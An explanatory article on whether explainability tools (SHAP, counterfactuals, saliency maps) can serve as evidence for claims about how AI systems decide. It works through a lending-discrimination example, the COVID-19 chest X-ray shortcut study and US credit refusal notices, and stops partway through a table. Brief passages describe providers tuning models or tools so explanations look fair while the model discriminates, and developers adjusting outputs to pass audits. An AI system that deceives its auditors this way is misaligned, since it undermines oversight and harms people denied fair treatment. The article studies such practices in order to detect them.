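# Explainability tools as evidence for claims about how AI systems decide

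## Claims about AI decisions, the tools that explain them, and when an explanation is evidence

Explainability tools produce an account of how an AI system reached an output. Developers use them to find faults in their own systems. Banks, public agencies and AI companies also present the results as evidence for their claims about how a system decides, when someone outside the organization has reason to doubt those claims.

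Suppose a bank says that "this lending model does not use ethnicity". A rejected applicant wants to know whether that is true, and so do the regulator who enforces discrimination law, the court that hears the applicant's case, and perhaps a journalist who has noticed that refusals cluster in certain districts. They are outside parties, meaning that they must judge the claim without running the system. The bank is the provider, the party that builds or runs the system and usually also produces the explanation.

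The outside parties cannot inspect the model or its training data, because the bank treats the model as a trade secret and the data contain other customers' private details. Even full access would not immediately answer the question, because a credit model may weigh dozens or hundreds of facts about each applicant and its internal numbers are unlabeled. A model with no ethnicity field can also still use postcode as a proxy for ethnicity.

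### Verifiable claims

*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage et al., 2020) defines verifiable claims as statements that could turn out false and that evidence and arguments can make more or less likely to be true. It calls for precision but not certainty, and observes that developers' claims are often too vague to assess using public information.

The bank's claim is ambiguous. It might mean that the model has no ethnicity field, that changing an applicant's recorded ethnicity and nothing else never changes the decision, or that the model does not infer ethnicity from postcodes and similar facts. A list of the model's inputs shows whether there is an ethnicity field, but not whether the model infers ethnicity from other inputs.

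Brundage and colleagues listed ten mechanisms for making claims easier to check. Four concern institutions: third-party audits, red teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses), bounties for finding bias and safety faults, and sharing incident reports. Three concern hardware and computing power. The other three concern software: audit trails, privacy-preserving machine learning, and interpretability, which is the study of how and why a model works. They recommended more research on interpretability, with audits in mind, but warned that research without enough rigour could produce misleading explanations and so create unjustified trust.

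CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, turned the idea into a design pattern, *Verifiable Claim for AI System Artifacts*, which describes a platform where developers post claims and users check them. Auditors might issue certificates, users might report problems, and stakeholders might use analysis tools to examine the system themselves and gain insight into its decisions. One drawback CSIRO names is that some claims depend on third parties who may not be trustworthy. The same worry applies to a tool that the provider runs. A tool's output verifies a claim only if the output would have been different had the claim been false.

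Users may not be the ones who should check these claims. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration said in *Proof of Claims and Trustworthiness* (2024) that those who release AI systems should be responsible for proving that the systems perform as claimed.

### Claim, argument and evidence

Engineers who must show that an aircraft or a nuclear plant is safe often set out their case as claims, arguments and evidence. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) applies this scheme to AI. A claim is a true-or-false statement about a property of an object. Evidence is an artefact that establishes facts people can trust, such as a set of test results. The argument is the rule that connects the evidence to the claim.

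For the bank, the evidence might be a table showing that an explanation tool gave ethnicity a score close to zero on each of 5,000 past applications. This is evidence that the model did not use ethnicity only if the tool would have given ethnicity a higher score had the model used it. It is easy to assume this without noticing, and for some popular tools the assumption is wrong. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that for a family of tools that includes the widely used SHAP, a score of zero does not, in general, mean the output is insensitive to that input. It cites research on clinical trials that had taken near-zero scores as a sign that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on the survival results.

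*Explanation Beyond Intuition* (2025) similarly divides an explanation into a hypothesis about what part of a model does and the evidence that the hypothesis is accurate. A patient can understand how a drug works without following the clinical studies, because a pharmacologist can check them. Explanation tools often provide only a readable hypothesis, and the bank's customer has no equivalent expert to check it.

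### What the tools produce

Many explanations are post-hoc, meaning that a tool computes them after the fact for a model that people cannot understand directly. One kind, feature attribution, scores how much each input contributed to one output, for instance by comparing a loan applicant with others. The result might be that Mr Smith's low income was relevant to the refusal. Another kind, the counterfactual explanation, states what would have had to be different for the decision to change, for example that Mr Smith would have received the loan if he had earned 10,000 euros more.

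Researchers can also examine a language model's chain of thought and its activations. Chain of thought is the reasoning the model writes before it acts or answers. It comes from the model being examined and reads like a person's account of their motives. Activations are the numbers a neural network computes internally while processing an input. Researchers search them for the concepts the model is handling, sometimes by training another model to turn the numbers into sentences.

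Attributions and counterfactuals, at least, usually have no single right answer. In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) ran four tools on one model's prediction about one person. SHAP gave a large score to the first of the twelve inputs, while a tool called DiCE ranked the ninth input highest. Bordt and colleagues argue that a complicated model generally has no unique "true internal reason" for a decision, so whoever picks the tool also influences the explanation.

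Even within one kind of explanation, the explainer can choose which explanation to give. Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, describe a fictional lender, Bob, who truthfully tells a rejected applicant, Alice, that she would have got the loan with 10,000 euros more income and two more years of work. Bob also found, but withheld, another counterfactual explanation, that the model would have accepted Alice if she had identified as male. He had said he preferred explanations that change few facts, and the one he withheld changes only one.

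### Faithful and convincing explanations

Alice received a correct statement that misled her. Other explanations are wrong about the model itself. Faithfulness is how closely an explanation matches what produced the output, and an unfaithful explanation can still sound convincing. For example, people expect banks to consider income, so a refusal letter that cites low income sounds right whether or not the model used income.

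The same gap exists for readings of activations. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) describes a tool whose output says that a model is deciding to soften bad news, which is highly plausible but could still be unfaithful. The paper proposes using a check that can refute the explanation and whose outcome the explanation cannot influence. One blunt check it cites, from Adebayo and colleagues (2018), replaces the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, with random ones. If a method still produces the same explanation, it was not explaining anything about the model.

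*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) proposes testing an explanation by having an observer predict the model's answer to a slightly altered question, once with the explanation and once without it. A faithful explanation should make the predictions more accurate. Bob's explanation would fail this test because nothing in it would help Alice predict the decision on a man with her income and work history.

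Which explanation scores higher on such a test depends partly on the measure of faithfulness used. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) points out that different measures can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. Faithfulness also concerns only the model. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, show that an accurate model and a faithful explanation of it do not together establish how the world works. If the bank's model counts self-employment against applicants, a faithful explanation will show that, but it won't show whether self-employed people default more often, or why.

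### What an outside party can inspect

Checking faithfulness requires some access to the model. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes four forms of access. The table adds the position of most applicants, who have only the explanation, and applies each form to the bank's claim.

| Access | What the outside party gets | A possible check on the ethnicity claim |
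|---|---|---|
| Explanation only | A decision and the provider's account of it | Compare accounts with other applicants |
| Black-box | Outputs for any inputs it chooses | Submit pairs of applications that differ only in ethnicity, or only in postcode |
| Grey-box | Limited internal information, such as probabilities | Look for shifts too small to change the decision |
| White-box | The whole model, including weights and activations | Find an internal stand-in for ethnicity, alter it, and see whether decisions change |
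| Outside-the-box | Code, training data, documents, internal test results | See which fields the bank used and what its own tests found |

Several of these checks are interventions: the examiner changes an input or an internal state to see whether the behaviour changes.

Researchers disagree about how much access auditors need. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, argue for black-box access at minimum, because auditors can be sure that what they observe comes from the system, the provider need not reveal its design, and the same audit works on different models. Casper and colleagues answer that black-box results depend on which queries the auditor thinks of. A system can pass simple statistical tests for discrimination while its underlying reasoning stays biased, and a developer who knows the tests can adjust the outputs to pass them. The two positions overlap,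 since Cen and Alur accept that some questions need more than the minimum. A refused applicant has far less access than that minimum, with only one input, one output and a letter.

Having access to the model is also different from knowing how a provider chose its explanation. Hinns and colleagues simulated a lender who claimed to select counterfactuals with the fewest changes but secretly avoided any that altered sex, relationship or marital status. An auditor with the full stated procedure checked ten cases and found nothing wrong. Over 100 cases, eight explanations were worse than those the stated rule would have picked. Even a perfect match would have shown only that the explanations were consistent with the stated procedure, because the lender could have tried other procedures without disclosing them.

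Proposals for auditing the most advanced AI systems therefore tie the confidence an audit can provide to the access auditors have. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) sets out four assurance levels, ranging from an audit of a few weeks based on queries and limited inside information to continuous verification designed to detect active deception. Who conducts the audit also matters. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) reports that outsiders do not regard a company's internal audits as credible and independent.

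### When an explanation counts as evidence

An explanation supports a claim only if the explanation would be less likely to appear if the claim were false than if it were true. A verification meets this condition strongly because it is a check that would probably have failed if the claim were false.

Some invented numbers make this concrete. Take 200 lending models whose providers all claim not to use ethnicity. The claim is true of 100 and false of the other 100, so an outside party who knows nothing more should give any one of them even odds. Call an explanation clean if ethnicity plays no part in it. Suppose that providers can show a clean explanation for 90 of the 100 models where the claim is true, and for 30 of the 100 where it is false. A clean explanation then comes from one of 120 models, and the claim is true of 90 of those. Belief in the claim should rise from 50% to 75%:

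P(true | clean) = (0.9 × 0.5) / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5) = 0.75

If the providers try different tools and settings until they get a clean explanation, and so succeed in 90 of the 100 false cases as well, clean explanations come from 180 models. Half of those models have false claims, so belief stays at 50%. The explanation may be word for word the same as before, but it is now easier to obtain when the claim is false.

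Further explanations are evidence only under the same condition. In the original case, a clean result from another method with independent errors and the same success rates would raise belief in the claim to 90%. Ten more clean results from a provider who can produce them at will would add nothing. An explanation that shows the system using ethnicity is stronger evidence against the claim than a clean one is for it. In the original case, such an explanation appears for 10 of the true claims and 70 of the false ones, so belief in the claim drops to 12.5%.

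Real providers can push the 30 towards 90 in several ways. They can select, as Bob did, or, when tools disagree, use the one that gives the explanation they want. They can also build the deception into the model. The survey *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) describes set-ups in which standard tools consistently produce explanations that look fair while the deployed model discriminates.

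An explanation can be just as uninformative when the provider is honest but the tool is weak. Bilodeau and colleagues treat reading an explanation as a hypothesis test with two success rates, sensitivity and specificity. In the bank example, sensitivity is the share of ethnicity-using models that the test flags, and specificity is the share of other models that it clears. These rates were 70% and 90% at first, but became 10% and 90% once providers could produce clean explanations at will. Flagging one model in ten at random would achieve the same rates. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that for flexible models such as neural networks, no way of reading SHAP-type scores can guarantee better results than random guessing. This is a worst-case result, so such tools may still do well on many actual models, though experiments on eight standard datasets also found failures. They also found that once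 the question is precise, querying the model many times with altered inputs can outperform more complex attribution methods, though this requires black-box access.

The even starting odds are also a choice. Cen and Alur compare an audit's starting assumption to a legal presumption, which places the burden of proof on whoever wants to overturn it. An explanation that changes nobody's belief therefore hurts the side with the burden by leaving its claim unproven, whether that side is a bank arguing that its model ignores ethnicity or an applicant arguing that the model uses it.

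### Four uses of an explanation

How much all this matters depends on what the explanation is for. An explanation used to suggest a hypothesis need only be worth following up. Oh and Jin accept post-hoc explanations as a source of candidate hypotheses, provided that something external corroborates them. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, show why the follow-up is necessary, using a hypothetical translation model with an internal unit that makes it choose the masculine form in Spanish. If every doctor in the training data is male and every male is a doctor, the unit may represent "doctor" or "male", and only the "doctor" reading implies bias. Telling the two readings apart requires inputs of a kind not found in the training data.

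A single case can refute a claim. Bob's withheld counterfactual disproves "this model does not use gender", and anyone able to query the model can confirm the counterfactual by resubmitting Alice's application with only the gender field changed. The tool's faithfulness then hardly matters, because the tool has only identified which case to test.

Supporting a claim is much harder than refuting it, since "does not use ethnicity" covers every applicant the model will ever score. Hinns and colleagues find the same imbalance in checking for cherry-picking. One better counterfactual that the provider passed over is enough to expose it, but ruling it out can require checking every admissible explanation, which is generally infeasible. The likelihood test therefore applies in full when an explanation is used to support a claim.

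An explanation can also give someone grounds to contest a decision. It has to be true of that person's case and specific enough to dispute, but it need not establish anything about the model as a whole. Bordt and colleagues doubt that post-hoc explanations will work for this purpose where the parties' interests conflict. A developer looking for a fault wants the most revealing explanation, but a bank that expects a challenge has an incentive to give one that nobody can contest. If the bank's letter cites low income, an applicant can correct a wrong salary figure, but she can't tell from the letter whether her ethnicity counted against her.

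## Chest X-ray models for COVID-19: image explanations that refuted a claim of accuracy

In 2020, when some places were short of laboratory tests for COVID-19, several research groups reported neural networks that detected the disease in chest X-rays with high accuracy. Some also published a few heat maps, colored overlays marking the parts of an image that most affected the network's output. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020; final version in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2021), DeGrave, Janizek and Lee examined whether networks built this way had learned to recognize the disease.

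Readers of the reports could easily confuse the conclusion that the networks were accurate with the conclusion that their accuracy came from signs of disease in the lungs and would therefore carry over to patients at other hospitals.

### Testing on images from other hospitals

Many of the groups took all their X-rays of COVID-19 patients from one set of sources and all their other X-rays from another. Any consistent difference between the sources, such as the style of lettering on the film, then predicts the diagnosis perfectly. Janizek told the Allen School (2021), the computer science school where the study was done, that this lets a system "learn to recognize datasets instead of learning any true disease pathology".

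DeGrave and colleagues trained their own networks on a dataset of the same kind. It combined 408 COVID-19 X-rays, collected from scientific publications and websites, with 112,120 X-rays of other patients from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). They also built a second dataset that looked fairer, with 1,596 positive and 96,270 negative X-rays from the region of Valencia in Spain. They tested each network on unseen images from its own dataset and on the other dataset.

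The researchers measured performance by AUC, the probability that a network gives a randomly chosen COVID-19 image a higher score than a randomly chosen image without COVID-19. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. In *Auditing the Reasoning Processes of Medical-Image AI*, a dissertation that includes a fuller text of the study, DeGrave (2024) reports that the network trained on the mixed sources fell from 0.992 on images from those sources to 0.76 on the Valencia images. The Valencia network fell from 0.995 on Valencia images to 0.70 on the mixed-source images. The first network lost about half of its advantage over guessing, and the second lost about 60%. Nine other network designs, three of them made specifically for COVID-19, also did much worse on images from sources they weren't trained on.

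The gap remained when the researchers counted only the Valencia X-rays in which a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19. This is evidence against a more innocent explanation, that X-rays chosen for publication show the disease more clearly than those in Valencia, where a laboratory test decided who counted as positive.

This test refuted the claim that the accuracy would carry over, and it needed no explanation tool. But it couldn't show what the networks were using instead of signs of lung disease.

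### From a gradient to a heat map

To find out, the researchers turned to saliency maps, a form of feature attribution that scores each pixel of an image. The simplest kind takes four steps:

1. The network reads the X-ray as a grid of brightness values and outputs a score S for COVID-19.
2. Software computes the gradient of S with respect to each pixel, ∂S/∂xᵢ. This is the rate at which the score would change if that pixel became slightly brighter and all the others stayed the same.
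3. The software usually drops the plus and minus signs and rescales the values so that the largest is 1.
4. It displays each value as a color at the pixel's position, often on top of the X-ray.

For a toy model with two pixels and the score S = 3x₁ − 0.5x₂, the gradients are 3 and −0.5. The first pixel gets the full color, 1, and the second gets 0.17. A real network's gradients differ from one image to the next.

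Gradients describe only small changes. Once a network is nearly certain, small changes to any pixel may barely move the score, even for the pixels that made it certain. DeGrave and colleagues therefore used a method called Expected Gradients, which compares the image x with many baseline images x′, in their case COVID-negative X-rays from the training data:

φᵢ(x) = E[(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ]

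f is the network's output, and raising α from 0 to 1 gradually blends the baseline image into the real one. The method averages the gradient over these blends, multiplies it by the difference between the two images at that pixel, and averages the result over the baselines. In the toy model, if the first pixel were as bright as the baseline average, it would now score zero despite its gradient of 3. The map shows which pixels make this X-ray score differently from a typical negative one.

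Another popular method, Grad-CAM, works on the network's last layer of visual features instead of single pixels. Its maps are coarser, often a grid of about ten by ten cells that software enlarges to cover the image.

### Markers, shoulders and borders

The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also often highlighted laterality markers, the letters that label the patient's left or right side, and arrows and notes that appeared only on the images taken from publications. In one positive X-ray, the most strongly highlighted regions were the bottom corners, outside the lungs, and in another the only highlighted region was the diaphragm.

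DeGrave and colleagues then tested these suggestions by swapping the markers between a positive and a negative X-ray. The network's estimated probability of COVID-19 for the negative image rose from about one in a million to about 50%. Its estimate for the positive image fell but stayed near 99%. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size in each image. Only four raised the negative image's estimate by more than the marker did, and none lowered the positive image's estimate by more.

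The researchers also moved the shoulders in a negative X-ray to the top corners, where shoulders tend to appear in the positive images. The model's estimated chance of COVID-19 rose from roughly 1 in 76,000 to 1 in 120. Both kinds of edit had similar effects across a random sample of X-rays.

The researchers also looked for shortcuts in the data by training separate networks to redraw negative X-rays to resemble positive ones, and the reverse. These networks altered the lungs, as a radiologist would expect, but often also altered markers and borders. The original classifiers reliably assigned the redrawn images to the opposite class, so the changes included most of the features the classifiers relied on.

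The researchers cropped away the edges of the X-rays, which removed the markers, and retrained the networks, but performance at other hospitals did not improve. DeGrave's explanation is that the images contained many redundant shortcuts, so a network that lost one could use another.

The external test can also miss shortcuts. In both datasets, a higher proportion of men than women had COVID-19, and the same type of network could predict a patient's sex from an X-ray very accurately. A network that used sex to predict COVID-19 would therefore have kept that part of its accuracy in the new hospitals. DeGrave and colleagues concluded that external testing is not sufficient on its own and that explanation methods should be required before clinical use.

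### The maps that had found nothing wrong

Other groups had already used saliency maps on such networks and noticed no shortcuts. According to DeGrave, they typically reported maps for one to three X-rays. The study that introduced COVID-Net, one of the best-known models, showed three. DeGrave and colleagues suspected COVID-Net had also learned shortcuts, because its training data were similar and a model with the same design lost accuracy in their external test. They could not tell whether more maps would have revealed the problem or whether COVID-Net's explanation tool, which was not publicly available, was unable to show it.

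The small number of maps matters because a few maps can miss a network's shortcuts. If, hypothetically, shortcuts were visible in 30% of a network's maps, three maps chosen at random would show none 34% of the time. With thirty maps, that would almost never happen.

DeGrave and colleagues could do their audit because large collections of X-rays were public. Nobody could audit several other models this way, because their training data were private. DeGrave and colleagues mostly tested the published methods by training new networks, so their results are less direct evidence about any particular finished model. Imaging Technology News reported evidence that multiple hospitals had deployed COVID-Net, though it was unclear whether they used it on patients or only for research. DeGrave thought clinical use was rare or nonexistent.

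Researchers continued to publish reassuring maps. *Human-level COVID-19 diagnosis from low-dose CT scans*, a 2022 paper on CT rather than X-ray images, shows Grad-CAM maps for three image slices and says the model is "paying attention to relevant locations of the image". The maps may be right, but three chosen examples are weak evidence of how the model classifies scans from thousands of patients.

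### Replacing the model with random numbers

A sensible-looking saliency map may not depend on what the network has learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested this by replacing the learned weights of image classifiers with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down, until all the weights were random. At each stage they compared the new map with the original.

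Plain gradient maps and Grad-CAM maps changed when the network's weights were randomized. Maps from Guided Backpropagation, a variant of the gradient method that discards negative values as it works back through the network, barely changed even when every weight was random. The same was true of Guided Grad-CAM, which combines Guided Backpropagation with Grad-CAM.

A second test trained networks on shuffled labels, so that a picture of a 0 might be labeled 7, until the networks had memorized more than 95% of the labels. Such networks can only guess on new images, but Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of the strokes of a handwritten digit.

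The maps looked reasonable because they mostly traced the outlines in the picture. Adebayo and colleagues got very similar images from an edge detector, a simple filter that involves no trained model. If a map looks the same for a trained network and one with random weights, it is not evidence that the trained network has learned to recognize disease.

Some methods, such as Integrated Gradients, which Expected Gradients extends, fell in between. The shape of a bird remained visible in its images after the researchers randomized several blocks of the network, although the pattern of positive and negative values had broken down almost immediately. A reader looking only at the picture could have missed the change. This is one reason the marker swaps mattered so much in the COVID-19 study.

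*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that the results of the randomization test depend on the task and the images. When each picture contained two objects and only one determined the label, Guided Backpropagation highlighted the right object and passed. So failing the original test doesn't rule out a method for every purpose, and passing it shows only that the map depends on the trained network in some way, not that the map is faithful.

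### Radiologists and individual patients

In 2022, Saporta and colleagues found that all seven saliency methods they tested located abnormalities on chest X-rays less accurately than radiologists did. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria made a similar comparison for two newer networks in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026), using radiologists' markings from Stanford Hospital. Across 520 findings, the hottest point of the Grad-CAM map fell inside the area radiologists had outlined 57.5% of the time for one network and 38.1% for the other. When separate radiologists marked the single most representative point, it fell inside that area 88.8% of the time.

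A low score of this kind can mean either that the map misrepresents what the network used or that it correctly shows the network used something other than the disease. DeGrave's maps, which highlighted laterality markers, would have scored zero against a radiologist's outline even though they correctly showed what the network used.

Ghassemi and colleagues argued in 2021 that post-hoc explanations cannot assure a doctor or patient that an individual decision is correct, and that thorough validation of the model is a better basis for trust. One difficulty is that a saliency map shows which area of the image the network responded to, but not why. If it highlights the lower left lung, the network may have responded to an opacity caused by infection, the edge of the heart, or a tube. The doctor has to infer the reason, and will tend to infer a medical one. Health Exec's *Explainable AI’s pros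 ‘not what they appear’* describes a related argument by Babic and colleagues, who call the result "ersatz understanding".

Developers and auditors can look at hundreds of maps, notice a pattern and test it, as DeGrave and colleagues did. If a map misleads them, it does little harm because they will find the error in the next experiment. A doctor with one patient and one map can't do this, and Ghassemi's objection is to using a map as assurance about a patient, so it is compatible with developers and auditors using maps in this way.

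### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

*Artificial Intelligence in Infectious Disease Diagnostic Technologies*, a review from October 2025, still describes pictures of the lesions a model attends to as reliable support for clinicians' decisions. Experiments in 2026 tested that idea directly.

Chapagai and colleagues asked whether a plausible map helps distinguish correct findings from wrong ones. They trained two networks on NIH X-rays and evaluated 303,768 decisions from each on X-rays from the NIH, Stanford and two hospitals in Hanoi. They scored each map by dividing the share of its heat that fell on the chest by the share of the image that the chest filled. If the chest fills 60% of an image and holds 90% of the heat, the score is 1.5. A map with evenly spread heat scores 1.

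For the better-performing network, the typical score was between 1.55 and 1.67 at every site, whether the findings were correct or wrong. The researchers suggest the scores were similar because confident false alarms come from features that resemble disease, and these are usually in the chest too.

The following table shows how many of that network's positive findings were wrong, first among all of them and then among the half each method would keep.

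| Findings kept | Wrong at the NIH | Wrong in Hanoi |
|---|---|---|
| All positive findings | 63.6% | 56.6% |
| Half with the most chest-centered maps | 64.8% | 50.3% |
| Half in which the network was most confident | not given | 42.1% |

Choosing the better-looking maps slightly worsened results on the NIH data. It helped on the Hanoi data, but less than using the network's own confidence did. Chapagai and colleagues also built an error detector that combined confidence with the map score, and tuned it on the NIH data. The relation between map score and correctness was reversed in Hanoi, so adding the map score made the detector worse there. A hospital that bought such a detector could not have known this without labeled cases of its own. Both networks' Grad-CAM maps had passed a randomization test. The study examined only one property of the maps and did not observe radiologists using them,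 so it does not rule out other uses.

Newer medical systems answer questions about an image in words, and their developers may show attention maps of the parts of the image the system attended to. *Attention Without Grounding* (Sadanandan and Behzadan, 2026) tested such maps by dividing each X-ray into 256 squares, covering one square at a time with gray, and recording how far the model's preference for its answer fell. In three versions of Google's MedGemma, the attention given to a square had a weak negative correlation with the size of that fall, between −0.05 and −0.17. On a second dataset the correlation was slightly positive, at about 0.06. Neither result would justify using the maps to identify which parts of the image drove the answer.

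Another model, LLaVA-RAD, had a positive correlation of 0.14, but its answer stayed the same 99.1% of the time when it received only the text of the question, so it hardly used the image even though there was a heat map for it.

Covering parts of an image is also an imperfect check. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast MRI, notes that the results depend on the size of the covered patches, what replaces them, and whether the tester tracks the model's chosen answer or the correct one. Sadanandan and Behzadan tried other ways of filling the covered patches on their main dataset and found no positive correlation for the models they checked.

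### Why a map can discredit a model more easily than vouch for it

When a heat map centers on a hospital's marker, an auditor can test whether the model relies on that marker. If swapping the marker changes the score far more than swapping random patches does, the swap test, rather than the heat map, refutes the claim that the model relies only on signs of disease.

A map centered on the lungs does not show that a model is sound, because many faulty models can produce one. DeGrave describes systems for detecting a collapsed lung that relied on chest drains, the tubes doctors insert after diagnosing the condition. A drain lies in the chest, so a map that highlighted it could look anatomically correct. Other clues have no specific location in the image. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* found that COVID-19 and other images in COVIDx, a widely available X-ray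 dataset, differed in overall sharpness and contrast. A network could detect that difference from pixels in the lungs, and no highlighted spot would reveal it.

Supporting the claim therefore requires verification. DeGrave and colleagues came closest to this with a third dataset, whose positive and negative X-rays came from the same hospitals over the same period. It had about a twentieth as many images as the Valencia dataset. The maps for the network trained on it put more weight on the lungs but still showed some attention to shortcuts. The network's AUC of 0.80 on the mixed-source images, compared with 0.70 for the Valencia network, was stronger evidence of improvement.

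## Refused loans in the United States: reasons computed from a credit model

When a lender in the United States refuses someone credit, the applicant has a right to know why. This right comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which bans lending discrimination on grounds including race, sex and age, and from Regulation B, the federal rules that implement it. The lender normally has 30 days after receiving a complete application to send a notice that either lists the reasons or tells the applicant how to ask for them.

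Each list of reasons is a claim about how the lender decided. If a statistical model made the decision, the lender has to compute the reasons, often with a feature attribution tool. The applicant receives only these reasons, usually as a few phrases such as "income insufficient for amount of credit requested".

### What counts as a reason

Regulation B requires lenders to give specific reasons for refusing a loan, including the principal ones. Stating that the applicant fell short of a qualifying score is not enough. The official commentary on the regulation requires the reasons to relate to factors that the system scored, even if the applicant will not understand how a factor, such as the age of a car, relates to repaying a loan. Lenders don't have to explain how a factor counted, so "length of residence" is an acceptable reason. The commentary sets no fixed number of reasons, but says that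 more than four are unlikely to help the applicant.

In May 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the agency responsible for Regulation B, announced that lenders must give specific reasons for refusing a loan even when they rely on complex algorithms (CFPB, 2022). Its *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) rejected the defense that a model is too complicated for the lender to understand. In a footnote on explanation tools, the CFPB wrote that post-hoc explanations only approximate a model, so lenders must be able to validate the approximation, which may be impossible for models that are hard to interpret.

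In Circular 2023-03, the CFPB (2023) said that lenders using AI may not tick reasons from Regulation B's checklist of sample reasons unless those reasons accurately and specifically identify why they refused the loan. For example, if a model refused someone because of their profession, giving "insufficient projected income" as the reason would probably break the rules.

The CFPB withdrew both circulars on May 12, 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance* list. The agency called the withdrawal "not necessarily final" (quoted in America's Credit Unions, *Withdrawn! Sixty-Seven Pieces of Guidance Withdrawn by the CFPB*), but it will not enforce or rely on the circulars in the meantime. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC 2025) has published advice for consumer lawyers on still using them in lawsuits.

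Lenders must still give reasons for refusing a loan, because that duty comes from the act and the regulation, not from the circulars. A revision of Regulation B took effect on July 21, 2026, but it left the rules on refusal notices the same, as the compliance blog RiskTemplate (2026) notes. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) lists the changes, the largest of which removes "disparate impact", the doctrine that a practice can be discriminatory because of its effects alone.

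The CFPB now reads the act as covering only intentional discrimination. Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* points out that this still includes a lender deliberately using a neutral fact, such as a postcode, as a proxy for ethnicity. Courts may not accept the CFPB's reading, and RiskTemplate adds that claims based on effects remain available for home loans under the Fair Housing Act. For other loans, unequal refusal rates may no longer be enough, so someone who suspects discrimination may need evidence of what the model uses and why the lender built it that way.

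### Dividing a score among the inputs

Many attribution tools, including SHAP, are based on the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 as a fair way to divide a joint profit among partners. In a credit model, the inputs take the place of the partners. What they share is the gap between the applicant's score and the average score of a reference group, also called the baseline. The Shapley value of input i is

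φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where n is the number of inputs and the sum runs over every set S of inputs that does not contain i. The term v(S) is the average score when the inputs in S take the applicant's values and all others take values from the reference group. The second bracket is therefore the change in the score when the applicant's value for i replaces the reference group's. The first bracket is a weight, chosen so that φᵢ is the average of this change over all possible orders of replacing the inputs.

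Suppose a lender's score is 3 × income − 4 × debt, with both amounts in thousands of dollars. An applicant with an income of 40 and a debt of 20 scores 40, while the average applicant, with an income of 50 and a debt of 15, scores 90. Starting from the average applicant, changing the income to hers first lowers the score from 90 to 60. Changing the debt first lowers the score to 70, and then changing the income lowers it to 40. The income change lowers the score by 30 in both orders, so the Shapley value of income is −30. The same steps give −20 for debt, and the two values add up to the full difference of −50 points.

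When a model's inputs interact, the order in which they are added affects the result, so averaging over orders matters. The computation grows quickly with the number of inputs, since twenty inputs already have more than a million subsets. Tools therefore estimate the values from a sample or use shortcuts that suit a particular type of model.

A lender can turn the values into a notice in four steps:

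1. Choose a reference group and compute a value for each input.
2. Set aside the inputs that raised the applicant's score.
3. Merge inputs that an applicant would regard as one reason, such as payments 30, 60 and 90 days late.
4. Translate the largest remaining values into standard phrases, called reason codes, and print up to about four of them.

Merging related inputs can change the order of the reasons. If three late-payment inputs have values of −8 each and debt has −20, debt comes first. Merging the late-payment inputs gives them a total of −24, which puts them ahead of debt.

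### Two reference groups, two main reasons

The lender in the example could also have compared the applicant with people it approved. Suppose the average approved applicant has an income of 48 and a debt of 10, which gives a score of 104.

| Reference group | Income | Debt | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average applicant (50, 15) | 3 × (40 − 50) = −30 | −4 × (20 − 15) = −20 | Income |
| Average approved applicant (48, 10) | 3 × (40 − 48) = −24 | −4 × (20 − 10) = −40 | Debt |

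The arithmetic is correct both times. The model, the applicant and the refusal are the same, and only the comparison group has changed. Her income is far below what is usual among all applicants, and her debt is far above what is usual among successful ones. "The main reason was income" is therefore incomplete without "compared with the average applicant", which refusal notices don't normally include.

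The official commentary on Regulation B accepts a comparison either with all applicants or with applicants who scored at or slightly above the pass mark. (The approved group in the table is a little different, since it includes people who passed easily.) A lender can therefore follow the commentary and still have a choice of main reason. This choice matters little to the applicant if the notice has room for both income and debt. But when the model has hundreds of inputs and the notice has room for only four reasons, the choice can determine whether a factor appears at all.

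### Inputs that move together

Real inputs are also correlated, so it matters how a tool fills in the missing ones when it computes v(S). As an extreme case, suppose the lender also records the average income in the applicant's district, and this always equals the applicant's own income. The lender's model ignores district income. A second lender splits the weight on income equally between the two, with a score of 1.5 × income + 1.5 × district income − 4 × debt, so the two lenders reach the same decision on every real applicant.

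An explainability tool can fill in the missing inputs by drawing them independently, which means scoring imaginary people whose income differs from their district's. Or it can keep the combinations realistic, so that if the district income is 40, it sets the applicant's own income to 40 as well. The table compares the applicant with the average applicant, and its values are calculated on the assumption that debt is unrelated to income.

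| Model | Missing inputs | Income | District income | Debt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores district | Independent | −30 | 0 | −20 |
| Ignores district | Realistic | −15 | −15 | −20 |
| Uses district | Independent | −15 | −15 | −20 |
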